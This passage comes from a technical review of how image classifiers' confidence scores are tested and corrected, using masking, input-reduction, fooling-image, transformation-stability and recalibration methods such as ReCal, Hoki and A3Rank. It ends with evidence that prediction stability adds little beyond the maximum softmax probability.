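When Tian and colleagues included wrong predictions, they found violations much more common among these than among correct ones. The table compares the accuracy of predictions that violated each relation with that of the rest, for the most and least accurate ImageNet networks.

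| Network | Object masked: violation | Object masked: no violation | Background masked: violation | Background masked: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNetLarge | 46.7% | 84.0% | 49.4% | 88.4% |
| MobileNet | 21.5% | 71.4% | 42.8% | 82.7% |

From these figures, object violations cover about 11% of NASNetLarge's errors and background violations about 43%.

Some of this association comes from the design. Even when the network was wrong, Tian and colleagues masked or kept the annotated object rather than the predicted one. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a ball, the annotated class is "ball" and the network predicts "dog". Masking the ball removes the main alternative to "dog", so certainty should rise. Masking everything except the ball removes the dog, so the prediction should change. The original prediction then violates both relations, even though both changes are reasonable.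 The procedure also requires the correct object's location, so a tester can't use it unchanged to find errors in unlabelled photographs.

On COCO, object violations were a poor sign of error. For one of the three networks, predictions that violated the object relation were correct more often (41.7%) than the rest (34.2%).

### Removing nearly everything

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed far more of the input. They measured a word's importance by how much confidence in the original answer falls without it:

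$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the original answer $y$ given the text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. They estimated each word's importance from the network's gradients, deleted an unimportant word, and repeated the process while the answer stayed the same. They searched over different deletion orders and found the shortest text that still gave the original answer.

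| Task | Words left on average | Confidence after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a passage (SQuAD) | 2.3 | Slightly lower |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 1.5 | Slightly lower |
| Answering a question about an image (VQA) | 2.3 | Higher |

In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could no longer do the tasks well with the shortened inputs. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on the image questions, and from 76% to 28% on sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. On contradictory pairs, it fell only to 61%.

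A less extreme deletion gives clearer evidence of a fault. A passage describes where two American football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. Removing "Broncos" from the question makes it impossible to tell which team is meant, so an ideal classifier should divide its confidence between the two places. The network's confidence barely changed, going from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end.

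Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on pixels in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) remained. Three networks' mean confidence in the original class was 0.012 to 0.035 higher on the remaining pixels than on the full images. On ImageNet, a network needed on average only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table around a pizza.

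In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) worked without real images. They started from random images or simple patterns, altered them at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class. On handwritten digits, 200 rounds produced unrecognisable images with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds of changing pixels independently, but 88.1% after 5,000 rounds of a method that favours regular patterns.

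These networks are old, but small modern ones can fail the same way. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained a second network to generate images that a fixed classifier would assign to a chosen class with near certainty. This worked for every class in four datasets, including CIFAR-10. They show examples but report no success rate or measured distance from the training images, so their results establish that such images exist but not how easily they arise.

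Both searches were designed to find images that produce high confidence, so they provide little evidence about how often ordinary inputs do. A network could be well calibrated on photographs and still assign 0.99 confidence to images that no camera would take. Like the ReLU result on inputs far from the training data, these images show that high confidence doesn't prove that an input resembles the training data.

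### Could the remaining pixels justify the confidence?

Carter and colleagues argue that their 5% remnants contain real statistical evidence. They compared networks trained and tested on different versions of CIFAR-10. These are the results for one architecture, an 18-layer network:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
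| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

In the fourth row, networks that never saw a full image during training classified new remnants almost perfectly. But a trained network had selected the surviving pixels to support its own prediction, which was usually correct, so their positions may reveal the class, much as a crop around the fox does when someone who knows the label chooses it. The last row avoids this problem by using randomly chosen pixels. Networks still reached five times the accuracy of guessing, so sparse pixels do carry evidence, though this comparison can't justify near-certainty.

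Another check is to give the reduced input to a second network. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's selected pixels to another with the same design but a different random start, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%, so much of the first network's confidence depended on patterns specific to that network. On SNLI, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found that a different architecture gave the same answer as the original model to 81.3% of 150 reduced inputs. The surviving words may be real clues, since earlier researchers had shown that SNLI's second sentences often reveal the answer without the first, or the two networks could share a fault.

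Four people classified the CIFAR-10 remnants with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people on full images. That doesn't prove the evidence is gone, since a change can make images harder for people to classify without making them harder for a classifier.

Comparing confidence with accuracy can't reveal overconfidence when the mask was chosen using the network's own output. The search kept the pixels that best preserved the network's answer, so accuracy on them is almost the same as on full images in the table, and high confidence looks justified. Feng and colleagues' search similarly rejected any deletion that changed the network's answer. A fairer test would measure confidence on the random 5% of pixels, where the same network is right only 10% of the time.

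### Separating the mask from the missing evidence

A mask removes evidence, but it also adds edges and blocks of colour that the network may never have seen in training. These can raise or lower confidence for reasons unrelated to the object. The shape of a mask can also be a clue. Filling the exact outline of a fox with grey leaves a fox-shaped silhouette, and Tian and colleagues suggest adding random padding around the outline to hide the shape.

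If a network is trained on damaged inputs, they no longer fall outside its training data. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a random fifth of the pixels missing, and found that they needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. Feng and colleagues trained their networks to be uncertain on reduced texts. SQuAD questions could then be shortened only to an average of 5.0 words without changing the answer, up from 2.3, and accuracy on full questions did not fall. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an added class for unrecognisable images. New searches for images that would fool the retrained ImageNet network reached a median confidence of only 11.7%, but the digit network was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. These results show that training can reduce the problem, but they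 don't show whether the original confidence came from real evidence, because a network that learns to be uncertain on damaged inputs may also fail to use the useful clues in them.

A tester who can't retrain the classifier can still separate the main explanations:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The mask itself affects confidence | Put a mask of the same size elsewhere, and try several fills | Confidence changes about as much wherever the mask is, or depends strongly on the fill |
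| The mask's shape reveals the class | Use the same rectangle on every image | Confidence falls once the shapes are identical |
| The background is real evidence | Score many masked images against their original labels | Accuracy is about as high as confidence |
| Confidence ignores the lost evidence | Use the same masked images | Accuracy falls well below confidence |

Scoring against the original labels assumes that the object is still there but hidden, for example because something blocks the camera. Tian and colleagues say instead that an image without a mouse should not be classified as "mouse". That is the right standard if the classifier will be used on scenes with no object. A classifier of foxes, dogs and cats has no correct answer for an empty wood, even if foxes live there, so the tester should check its confidence on real photographs of empty woods.

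### A boat on water

Suppose a classifier has the classes boat, duck, swimmer and car, and a photograph of a boat gives these results:

| Version | Prediction | Confidence | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | boat | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Boat masked | boat | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Equal area of water masked | boat | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| All the water masked | car | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Masking the boat lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.94 to 0.89, which satisfies Tian and colleagues' first relation. Masking an equal area of water has even less effect, so the grey rectangle alone changes little. But confidence remains high with the boat hidden, and whether that is justified depends on how often such scenes contain a boat.

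The tester collects 200 photographs of things on water and covers the main object in each with the same central rectangle. Suppose the classifier labels every image "boat" with a mean confidence of 0.93, but only 140 of the hidden objects are boats. Its accuracy is 0.70, so it is over-confident by 0.23. If 186 had been boats, a confidence of 0.93 would have been right, and the water would have been legitimate evidence.

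With the water masked, the prediction changes to "car", which violates the second relation. Either the classifier needs water to recognise a boat, or the solid grey surroundings cause the error. Real photographs of boats on trailers can distinguish these explanations. If the classifier recognises those boats, the grey fill is the more likely cause. If it labels many of them as cars, it relies too much on water. Even then, the confidence score may be sound, and the fault lies in the classification if about half of the predictions scored near 0.52 on such photographs are correct.

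## Using instability to find wrong predictions and miscalibrated groups

Invariance, severity and masking tests evaluate a classifier over many images, but users often have to decide whether to trust a single prediction. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "fox" with 0.90 confidence. Under five mild changes, the first photograph's score stays between 0.88 and 0.92, while the second's ranges from 0.35 to 0.95. The second prediction looks less trustworthy. Several methods use such differences to flag predictions that are probably wrong, or to find groups of images whose confidence scores need correcting.

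### Training a detector on the classifier's responses

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, trained a small second network, the detector, to predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and on five copies: one mirrored, one blurred horizontally, one turned to greyscale, one with 1.3 times the contrast and one slightly brightened.
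2. Sort the original's logits from largest to smallest, and put the logits of every copy in the same order of classes.
3. Keep only the first few classes: 5 for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet.
4. Join the six shortened lists into one, which gives 30 numbers for an STL-10 image.
5. Feed these numbers to the detector, which has two hidden layers of 70 units and outputs the probability of an error.

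The detector learns from labelled images outside the classifier's training set, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on images it was trained on.

The order of the classes in step 2 matters. Suppose a fox photograph and two copies produce these logits:

| Image | fox | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Mirrored | 3.0 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Blurred | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

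Keeping two classes gives the list 3.2, 1.7, 3.0, 1.8, 1.1, 2.4. The second number in the last pair is larger, which shows that blurring changed the predicted class. Sorting each row separately would turn that pair into 2.4, 1.1 and hide the change from the detector. The list also leaves out the class names, so the detector has to learn the general signs of an unreliable prediction rather than which animals are hard to recognise. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that leaving out the class names helped in most cases.

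### How much the transformations added

On STL-10, with a classifier that was right about 70% of the time, the AUROC for error detection was as follows:

| Error score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP of the original | 0.807 |
| Divergence between the original and one copy | 0.708 (greyscale) to 0.809 (mirrored) |
| Detector, original only | 0.813 |
| Detector, original and one copy | 0.821 to 0.834 |
| Detector, original and all five copies | 0.846 |

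The second row shows the simplest way to use instability, which is to take the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities and treat a large value as a sign of error. This did no better than the MSP, and plain stability scores also did poorly in later experiments. Like JS, KL divergence ignores the starting confidence, so an image that scores 0.55 before and after every change has a divergence of zero, although a calibrated classifier is wrong on 45% of such images. The detector can use both the confidence and its changes.

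The detector outperforms the MSP even on the original image alone, because it uses five logits instead of one probability and was trained on labelled errors. These differences account for 0.006 of the total AUROC gain of 0.039 on STL-10. They account for nearly half the gain on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.834 for the MSP, 0.848 for the detector on the original alone and 0.864 with the transformed copies. On ImageNet, with a network that was right 81% of the time, adding the copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875.

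Five copies helped more than one, probably because they carry partly different information. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that the divergences under different transformations were often weakly correlated, so an image that is stable when mirrored may still be unstable when blurred.

The detector also compared well with a method that estimated confidence from the network's internal features and worked best when the network was retrained for this. On one STL-10 network retrained this way, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.868 and the other method 0.866. On the ordinary network, the detector reached 0.846 and the other method 0.786. Bahat and Shakhnarovich presented these as the best results at the time, but most of the classifiers were much less accurate than current ones.

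### Images from classes the classifier never learned

A classifier whose only classes are fox, dog and cat will always misclassify a wolf. To imitate this problem, Bahat and Shakhnarovich removed two of STL-10's ten classes from the training data and tested on all ten. Averaged over ten choices of the missing pair, the AUROC was 0.715 for the MSP, 0.716 for the detector given only the original image, and 0.762 for the detector also given the transformed copies. Almost all of the improvement over the MSP here came from the transformations.

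Training this detector takes much more work, because nobody has examples of unknown classes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich instead held out each pair of the eight known classes in turn, trained a new classifier on the other six, and used its responses to the held-out pair as examples of unknown classes. One detector therefore required 28 extra classifiers, one for each pair, which a tester who has only the finished classifier cannot train.

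The result also mixes two tasks, because the detector was supposed to flag both images from unknown classes and misclassified images from known classes. The classifiers were right on about 57% of known-class images. If all ten classes are equally common, 100 test images include 20 from unknown classes and about 34 misclassified ones from known classes. Nearly two thirds of the images to be flagged therefore come from known classes, so the AUROC of 0.762 does not show how well the detector recognises unknown ones.

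The choice of training examples mattered more when the unfamiliar images came from a different collection. On a mixture of STL-10 images and photographs of house numbers, a detector trained only on STL-10 had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.818 for the MSP. Adding CIFAR-100 images to its training data as examples of unfamiliar input raised the detector's AUROC to 0.898.

### Averaging the copies

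The detector may have gained from the copies by averaging their predictions rather than by measuring stability. The average of six imperfect estimates of the class probabilities is usually better than any one of them, and a network that receives all six sets of logits can learn to average them.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's later paper, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), drops the trained detector and instead averages the softmax outputs over the original image and its transformed copies, which requires no labels. The earlier cat photograph scored 0.90 as a cat on the original and 0.88, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.82 on its four copies. The average of all five scores is 0.66, lowered mainly by the third copy, where the prediction reversed.

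An even simpler method is to count the classifier's votes across altered copies of an input. *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation* (2024) gives the example of an animal image that is classified as a giraffe in two altered copies and a gorilla in a third, which suggests a confidence of about two thirds. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this kind of score was well calibrated. But with three votes, the winning share can only be one third, two thirds or one, so a finer score requires more runs. And if the classifier makes the same wrong prediction on every copy, that prediction still gets a confidence of 1.

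### Recalibrating groups of images

Jang and colleagues' 2020 method, ReCal, uses transformations to correct confidence scores. It shrinks or darkens each image, which should lower the confidence but keep the predicted class the same. It then sorts the images into four groups by whether the class changed and whether the confidence rose, and fits a separate temperature to each group. Applying these temperatures doesn't change the predicted classes.

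In an invented example, a two-class classifier gives each of 1,000 labelled photographs a confidence of 0.85. The tester shrinks every photograph to half its size and records whether the predicted class changes, which splits the photographs into two groups.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged | 800 | 720 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
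| Class changed | 200 | 130 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The original scores are perfectly calibrated overall, so ordinary temperature scaling would not change them. But they are 0.05 too low in the first group and 0.20 too high in the second. Using a temperature of 0.79 for the first group and 2.80 for the second corrects both errors and raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.66.

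The ECE is zero before and after, so it does not reflect this improvement, but the Brier score falls from 0.1275 to 0.1175. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

A temperature fitted to a small group may reflect chance, so ReCal pulls each one towards 1:

$$T_k = 1 + \frac{|G_k|}{N}\,(\hat{T}_k - 1)$$

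Here $\hat{T}_k$ is the fitted temperature, $|G_k|$ is the number of images in group $k$, and $N$ is the total number of images. The second group contains a fifth of the photographs, so its temperature drops from 2.80 to 1.36, and its confidence falls only to 0.78. ReCal then draws another transformation at random from a pool of 10 or 20, regroups the images and fits new temperatures. If the second round produced the same two groups, the smaller group's confidence would fall to 0.74. ReCal stops when the ECE barely changes or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A new image goes through the same sequence of transformations and temperatures.

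### What ReCal achieved

Jang and colleagues first checked whether the groups differ. They shrank 25,000 ImageNet photographs to half size and grouped the predictions of a 152-layer network whose overall ECE was 0.020.

| Predicted class | Confidence | Photographs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same or lower | 10,540 | 0.016 |
| Unchanged | Higher | 3,744 | 0.029 |
| Changed | Same or lower | 8,444 | 0.026 |
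| Changed | Higher | 2,272 | 0.044 |

The predictions that responded as expected were the best calibrated, and those that broke both expectations were the worst. But group size exaggerates the contrast, because chance moves each bin's accuracy further from its confidence in a small group. If the scores filled fifteen bins evenly, a perfectly calibrated group of 2,272 images would have an expected ECE of about 0.025, compared with 0.012 for a group of 10,540. On this rough estimate, chance explains about half of the difference between the first and last rows.

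The strength of the transformation also matters. When Jang and colleagues shrank the photographs to a tenth of their size, the predicted class changed without a rise in confidence for 24,596 of the 25,000. Because nearly every image fell into one group, the grouping provided almost no information.

They then compared ReCal with temperature scaling, vector scaling (which fits a separate multiplier for each class) and two more elaborate methods, MS-ODIR and Dir-ODIR. They used five networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, and tried three settings of ReCal. On ImageNet, every setting beat all the other methods:

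| ImageNet network | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | ReCal, three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.013 to 0.017 |
| ResNet152 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.013 to 0.017 |

On CIFAR, ReCal had the lowest ECE on seven of the twelve networks if one picks the best setting for each network after seeing the test results. With the same setting for every network, it had the lowest ECE on only three to five. The second result is the fairer guide because a tester has to choose the setting before seeing the test results.

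The Brier scores are more informative than the ECE, which can miss improvements from grouping. Even with the best setting, ReCal lowered the Brier score by less than 2% on every network compared with temperature scaling, whereas the score fell by 8% in the invented example. The groups in these datasets therefore seem to have differed from each other much less than those in the example.

### Adding noise to the logits

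The same researchers' next method, Hoki, doesn't transform images at all. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, add random noise to an image's logits a thousand times and record the share $\gamma$ of noisy versions that keep the predicted class. Two accuracies, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, come from labelled images. Over all pairs of an image and a noise sample, $\alpha$ is how often the original prediction is right when the class survives the noise, and $\beta$ is how often it is right when the class changes. The confidence for an image is then

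$$p = \alpha\gamma + \beta(1-\gamma).$$

For the 152-layer ImageNet network, $\alpha$ was 0.855 and $\beta$ was 0.527. If an image's predicted class stayed the same under 90% of the noise samples, its confidence would start at 0.82; at 50%, it would start at 0.69. Hoki sorts the images into fifteen bins by these scores, estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again inside each bin, and repeats until the bins stop changing.

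Hoki had the lowest ECE on 8 of 15 combinations of dataset and network, including all four ImageNet networks. On the 152-layer network, Hoki's ECE was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for ReCal and 0.020 for temperature scaling. Fitting Hoki took 34 seconds, while ReCal took almost 20 hours.

This success provides little evidence about testing with transformed images, because Hoki passes no new image through the network. The original logits and the noise determine $\gamma$ completely. Hoki is a more flexible way to recalibrate the original output, and it cannot detect the problem when a photograph has a large logit margin but changes class after a slight blur.

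The formula for $p$ also does not guarantee a useful score. Within any bin, accuracy equals $\alpha\gamma + \beta(1-\gamma)$ by the rules of probability, whatever the noise. Jang and colleagues prove that a score is perfectly calibrated if its mean confidence in each bin equals this quantity, but a classifier could meet this condition by using its overall accuracy as the confidence for every image. They acknowledge that this can produce a low ECE, and they choose the noise that spreads the scores most widely.

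The paper, also listed as *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021), gives an upper limit on the calibration error for future images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} + \frac{J\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{4}{\delta}},$$

where $J$ is the number of bins and $N$ the number of labelled test images. This assumes that the test images are independent, come from the same distribution as the future ones and played no part in fitting the score. A new camera could therefore invalidate the limit.

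The limit is also very loose. With 15 bins, 25,000 images and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the second term is 0.28, so an ECE of 0.005 guarantees only that the true error is below 0.29. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 20 million labelled images. The proof also has a gap. It uses the chance of a large deviation in the worst single bin, but it should add up the chances for all 15 bins, which raises the term to about 0.36. The limit doesn't depend on the noise, so it applies equally to any other confidence score.

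### Ranking over-confident errors for inspection

Sometimes a team has many unlabelled images but can label only some of them. Labelling the least confident predictions first finds many errors, but a system that already rejects low scores would catch most of them anyway. In *A3Rank*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to put the errors that pass such a filter near the top of the list of images to label.

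A3Rank runs the classifier on an image and on copies made with the augmentations used in its training, such as shifts or flips. It then finds the most common class among the copies, the majority class, and starts from the original confidence. Each copy changes the score according to its own prediction:

- A copy that predicts the original class adds its probability for that class minus its probability for the majority class.
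- A copy that predicts the majority class subtracts that class's lead over the original class, plus the original class's lead over the majority class on the unaltered image.
- A copy that predicts any other class subtracts that class's lead over the original class.

If the original class is also the majority class, the first two contributions are zero. People inspect the images with the lowest scores first. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels an image "bird" with a confidence of 0.95, but "cat" is the most common prediction on the copies.

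| Image | Predicted class | P(bird) | P(cat) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | bird | 0.95 | 0.02 | +0.95 |
| Copy 1 | another class, at 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Copy 2 | bird | 0.66 | 0.06 | +0.60 |
| Copy 3 | cat | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.28 |
| Copy 4 | cat | 0.16 | 0.60 | −1.37 |
| Total | | | | −1.19 |

For the third copy, "cat" leads "bird" by 0.35, and "bird" led "cat" by 0.93 on the original, for a total of 1.28. The score subtracts the 0.93 once for every copy classified as "cat", so high original confidence moves an image up the inspection list when several copies agree on a different class. If every copy had been classified as "bird", the score would have been 0.95, the original confidence. An over-confident error that the classifier repeats on every copy therefore ends up near the bottom of the list.

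Wei and colleagues tested the ranking with one small network design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection with ten classes. They took training images, added snow, frost, fog or brightness, and ranked them as if they had no labels. On CIFAR-10, they examined the first 5,000 of 50,000 images:

| Ranking | All errors | Errors above 0.7 | Errors above 0.8 | Errors above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
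| DeepGini | about 3,020 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissector | about 3,200 | 877 | 424 | 119 |
| A3Rank | about 3,400 | 1,174 | 664 | 270 |

DeepGini ranks images higher when their probability is spread over several classes, so it necessarily ranks the most confident errors last. Dissector is a stronger comparison because it measures how support for the prediction develops from layer to layer. A3Rank still found more than twice as many errors with confidence above 0.9 as Dissector did, but its advantage in finding errors of any confidence was much smaller.

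A team that labelled only the confident predictions on A3Rank's list, those scoring above 0.9, would find errors at least 2.5 times as fast as by choosing confident predictions at random. About 1,600 of the list's 5,000 images were correctly classified, so at most 1,870 can have scored above 0.9, including the 270 errors. Errors therefore make up at least 14% of the list's confident predictions, compared with 5.8% in the whole pool. The list probably missed most of the pool's confident errors, though. If at least half of the pool scored above 0.9, it contained 1,450 or more such errors, and the list caught fewer than one in five.

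Wei and colleagues report that A3Rank increased the share of over-confident errors among all errors found by an average of 163.63%, relative to the best competing methods. On CIFAR-10 at the 0.9 threshold, for example, that share was 3.7% with Dissector and 7.9% with A3Rank.

They also used the discovered errors to train a second filter, which rejects new images that produce similar signals inside the network. On CIFAR-10, it stopped 68% to 93% of the over-confident errors on a separate set of corrupted images, depending on the threshold. But they didn't measure how many correct predictions it rejected, so these figures don't show how well it distinguishes errors from correct predictions. They cite a low false-alarm rate from the paper that introduced the filtering technique, but that paper trained the filter on clean images, not on errors.

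### Labels, access and extra runs

The methods differ greatly in what they require of the tester:

| Method | Labels | Access to the classifier | Extra runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence under one change | None to rank images; some to choose a sensible threshold | Class probabilities | 1 |
| Averaging or voting | None | Class probabilities, or only the predicted class for voting | One per copy |
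| Bahat and Shakhnarovich's detector | Held-out images, about 40,000 for ImageNet | Logits | 5 |
| ReCal | Held-out images | Logits | 10 to 20 |
| Hoki | Held-out images, 25,000 for ImageNet and 5,000 for each CIFAR set | Logits | None |
| A3Rank, ranking only | None to rank; human labels for the images inspected | Class probabilities and the list of training augmentations | One per augmentation |
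| A3Rank with its second filter | The errors found by inspection | Signals inside the network | One per augmentation to rank; none for new images |

Methods that learn from labelled images also depend on where those images came from. Suppose a detector learns from sharp photographs that a prediction is usually wrong if it changes when the image is converted to greyscale. Night photographs may already be nearly grey, so the conversion would hardly alter them and wrong predictions would tend to stay the same. The tester would then need labelled night photographs to retrain the detector. Averaging needs no retraining, but the tester would still need those labels to check whether its scores match the classifier's accuracy at night.

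## Whether stability tells more than the original confidence score

Running a classifier on five or ten altered copies of every image is worth the extra computation only if the results improve on the original image's confidence score. They might not, because the unstable predictions may mostly be those whose top two classes were nearly tied to begin with. Those predictions already have low confidence, so the user could identify them without the extra runs. Proofs and experiments in an October 2026 preprint by Kalita and Singh suggest that this is largely what happens on ordinary images.

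### A flip requires a small margin

Let $z$ be the logits of the original image and $\Delta$ the change in each logit after a transformation. If the predicted class flips from $a$ to $b$, then $b$ has caught up with $a$ or overtaken it:

$$z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_a - z_b \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a.$$

The logit margin $\gamma$ is the gap between $a$ and the runner-up on the original image. Class $b$ was the runner-up or lower, so $\gamma \le z_a - z_b$. Therefore

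$$\gamma \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|.$$

For any two numbers, $(u+v)^2 \le 2(u^2+v^2)$, because the right side minus the left is $(u-v)^2$. Applying this to the two changes gives

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the size of the change, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the transformation.

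The fox photograph from earlier has a margin of 1.5. Its mirrored and blurred copies give these results:

| Version | fox | dog | cat | Size of the change | √2 × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 | | |
| Mirrored | 3.0 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Blurred | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Mirroring could not have flipped the prediction, because 0.35 is less than 1.5, but blurring could and did. The smallest change that could flip this prediction lowers "fox" by 0.75 and raises "dog" by 0.75, which ties them at 2.45. Its size is 0.75√2, or about 1.06, and multiplying that by √2 gives exactly 1.5, so no constant smaller than √2 would work.

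A large change in the logits doesn't have to flip the predicted class. Adding 5 to all three logits is a change of size 8.7, but it leaves every probability the same.

### When a flip adds information

Whether a prediction flips depends on its original logits and on how the transformation changes them. The user already has the original logits, so stability can improve error detection only if the transformation tends to change the logits differently for correct and wrong predictions that started with the same logits.

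Take 100 photographs with identical logits, of which the classifier gets 80 right, and blur them all. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Correct predictions that flip | Wrong predictions that flip | Accuracy if flipped | Accuracy if not flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move alike | 25% | 25% | 20 of 25 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Wrong ones move more | 10% | 50% | 8 of 18 (44%) | 72 of 82 (88%) |

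In the first row, a flip provides no information about whether the original prediction was right. In the second, it is a useful warning.

Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Label stability (LS) and confidence deviation (CD) can both be calculated from the original logits $z$ and the changes under each transformation. If those changes are independent of correctness once $z$ is known, then

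$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, \mathrm{LS}, \mathrm{CD}) = P(\text{correct} \mid z).$$

The best possible ranking orders predictions by their true probability of being correct, given the available information. So under the condition, no score built from the logits, LS and CD can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from the logits alone. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) may not be that best score, so stability could still have a higher AUROC than the MSP if the MSP uses the logits poorly.

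Flips can be associated with errors even when the condition holds. Suppose 1,000 images have small margins and 1,000 have large ones. Within each group, correct and wrong predictions flip equally often.

| Margin | Accuracy | Flip rate | Flipped | Correct among the flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 300 | 180 |
| Large | 95% | 2% | 20 | 19 |

Overall, the classifier is right on 62% of the images whose predicted label flips and 80% of the rest. Instability only identifies the images with small margins, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these two figures alone that it detects errors.

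The same problem can affect other measures of uncertainty. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), uncertainty scores from networks with built-in randomness detected errors with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The paper attributes this mostly to low-confidence predictions, which were both uncertain and often wrong, so it also tests the scores within narrow bands of confidence.

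### 201 evaluations on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh compared the MSP with LS and with the consistency score (CS), which combines LS and CD. They used the six mild transformations from their audit, with the same settings throughout, and 1,000 test images per evaluation. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, which determined the choice of images, the noise and, where they trained part of the network themselves, the training.

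The 201 evaluations cover five groups of networks. "Frozen" networks keep their weights from training on ImageNet, and only a new last layer is fitted.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Logit margin | CS | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional, four datasets | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers, four datasets | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
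| Thirteen varied frozen designs, CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Groups of five last layers on shared features | 36 | 0.851 | not reported | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The last four columns are AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions. CS did worse than the MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it was lower for all 16 combinations of network and dataset. CS beat the MSP in 6 of the 36 transformer evaluations, all on STL-10, and in 3 of the 42 evaluations of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

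The 201 evaluations are not independent, because seven of the thirteen varied designs also appear in the first two groups and each network appears three times under different seeds. The interval above allows for the repeated seeds, but the same result in five overlapping groups is weaker evidence than it would be in five separate groups.

The way CS combines the measurements does not seem to fully explain why it does worse than the MSP. Replacing CD with total variation raised the AUROC on the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.828. Rescaling CD raised it to 0.833, still well below the MSP's 0.876. Even choosing the best weight between LS and CD on the test images improved the AUROC by less than 0.001.

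CS did worse with stronger transformations, so the problem wasn't that the transformations were too mild. Kalita and Singh tested all six at five strengths on the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of CS fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest, while that of the MSP, which doesn't use the transformed images, stayed at 0.920.

A score that is worse than the MSP could still be useful alongside it. To check this, they fitted a logistic model, which combines several scores into one estimated probability that the classifier is correct. Adding LS to a model that already used the MSP and the logit margin raised the AUROC by 0.001, while adding both LS and CD lowered it by 0.001.

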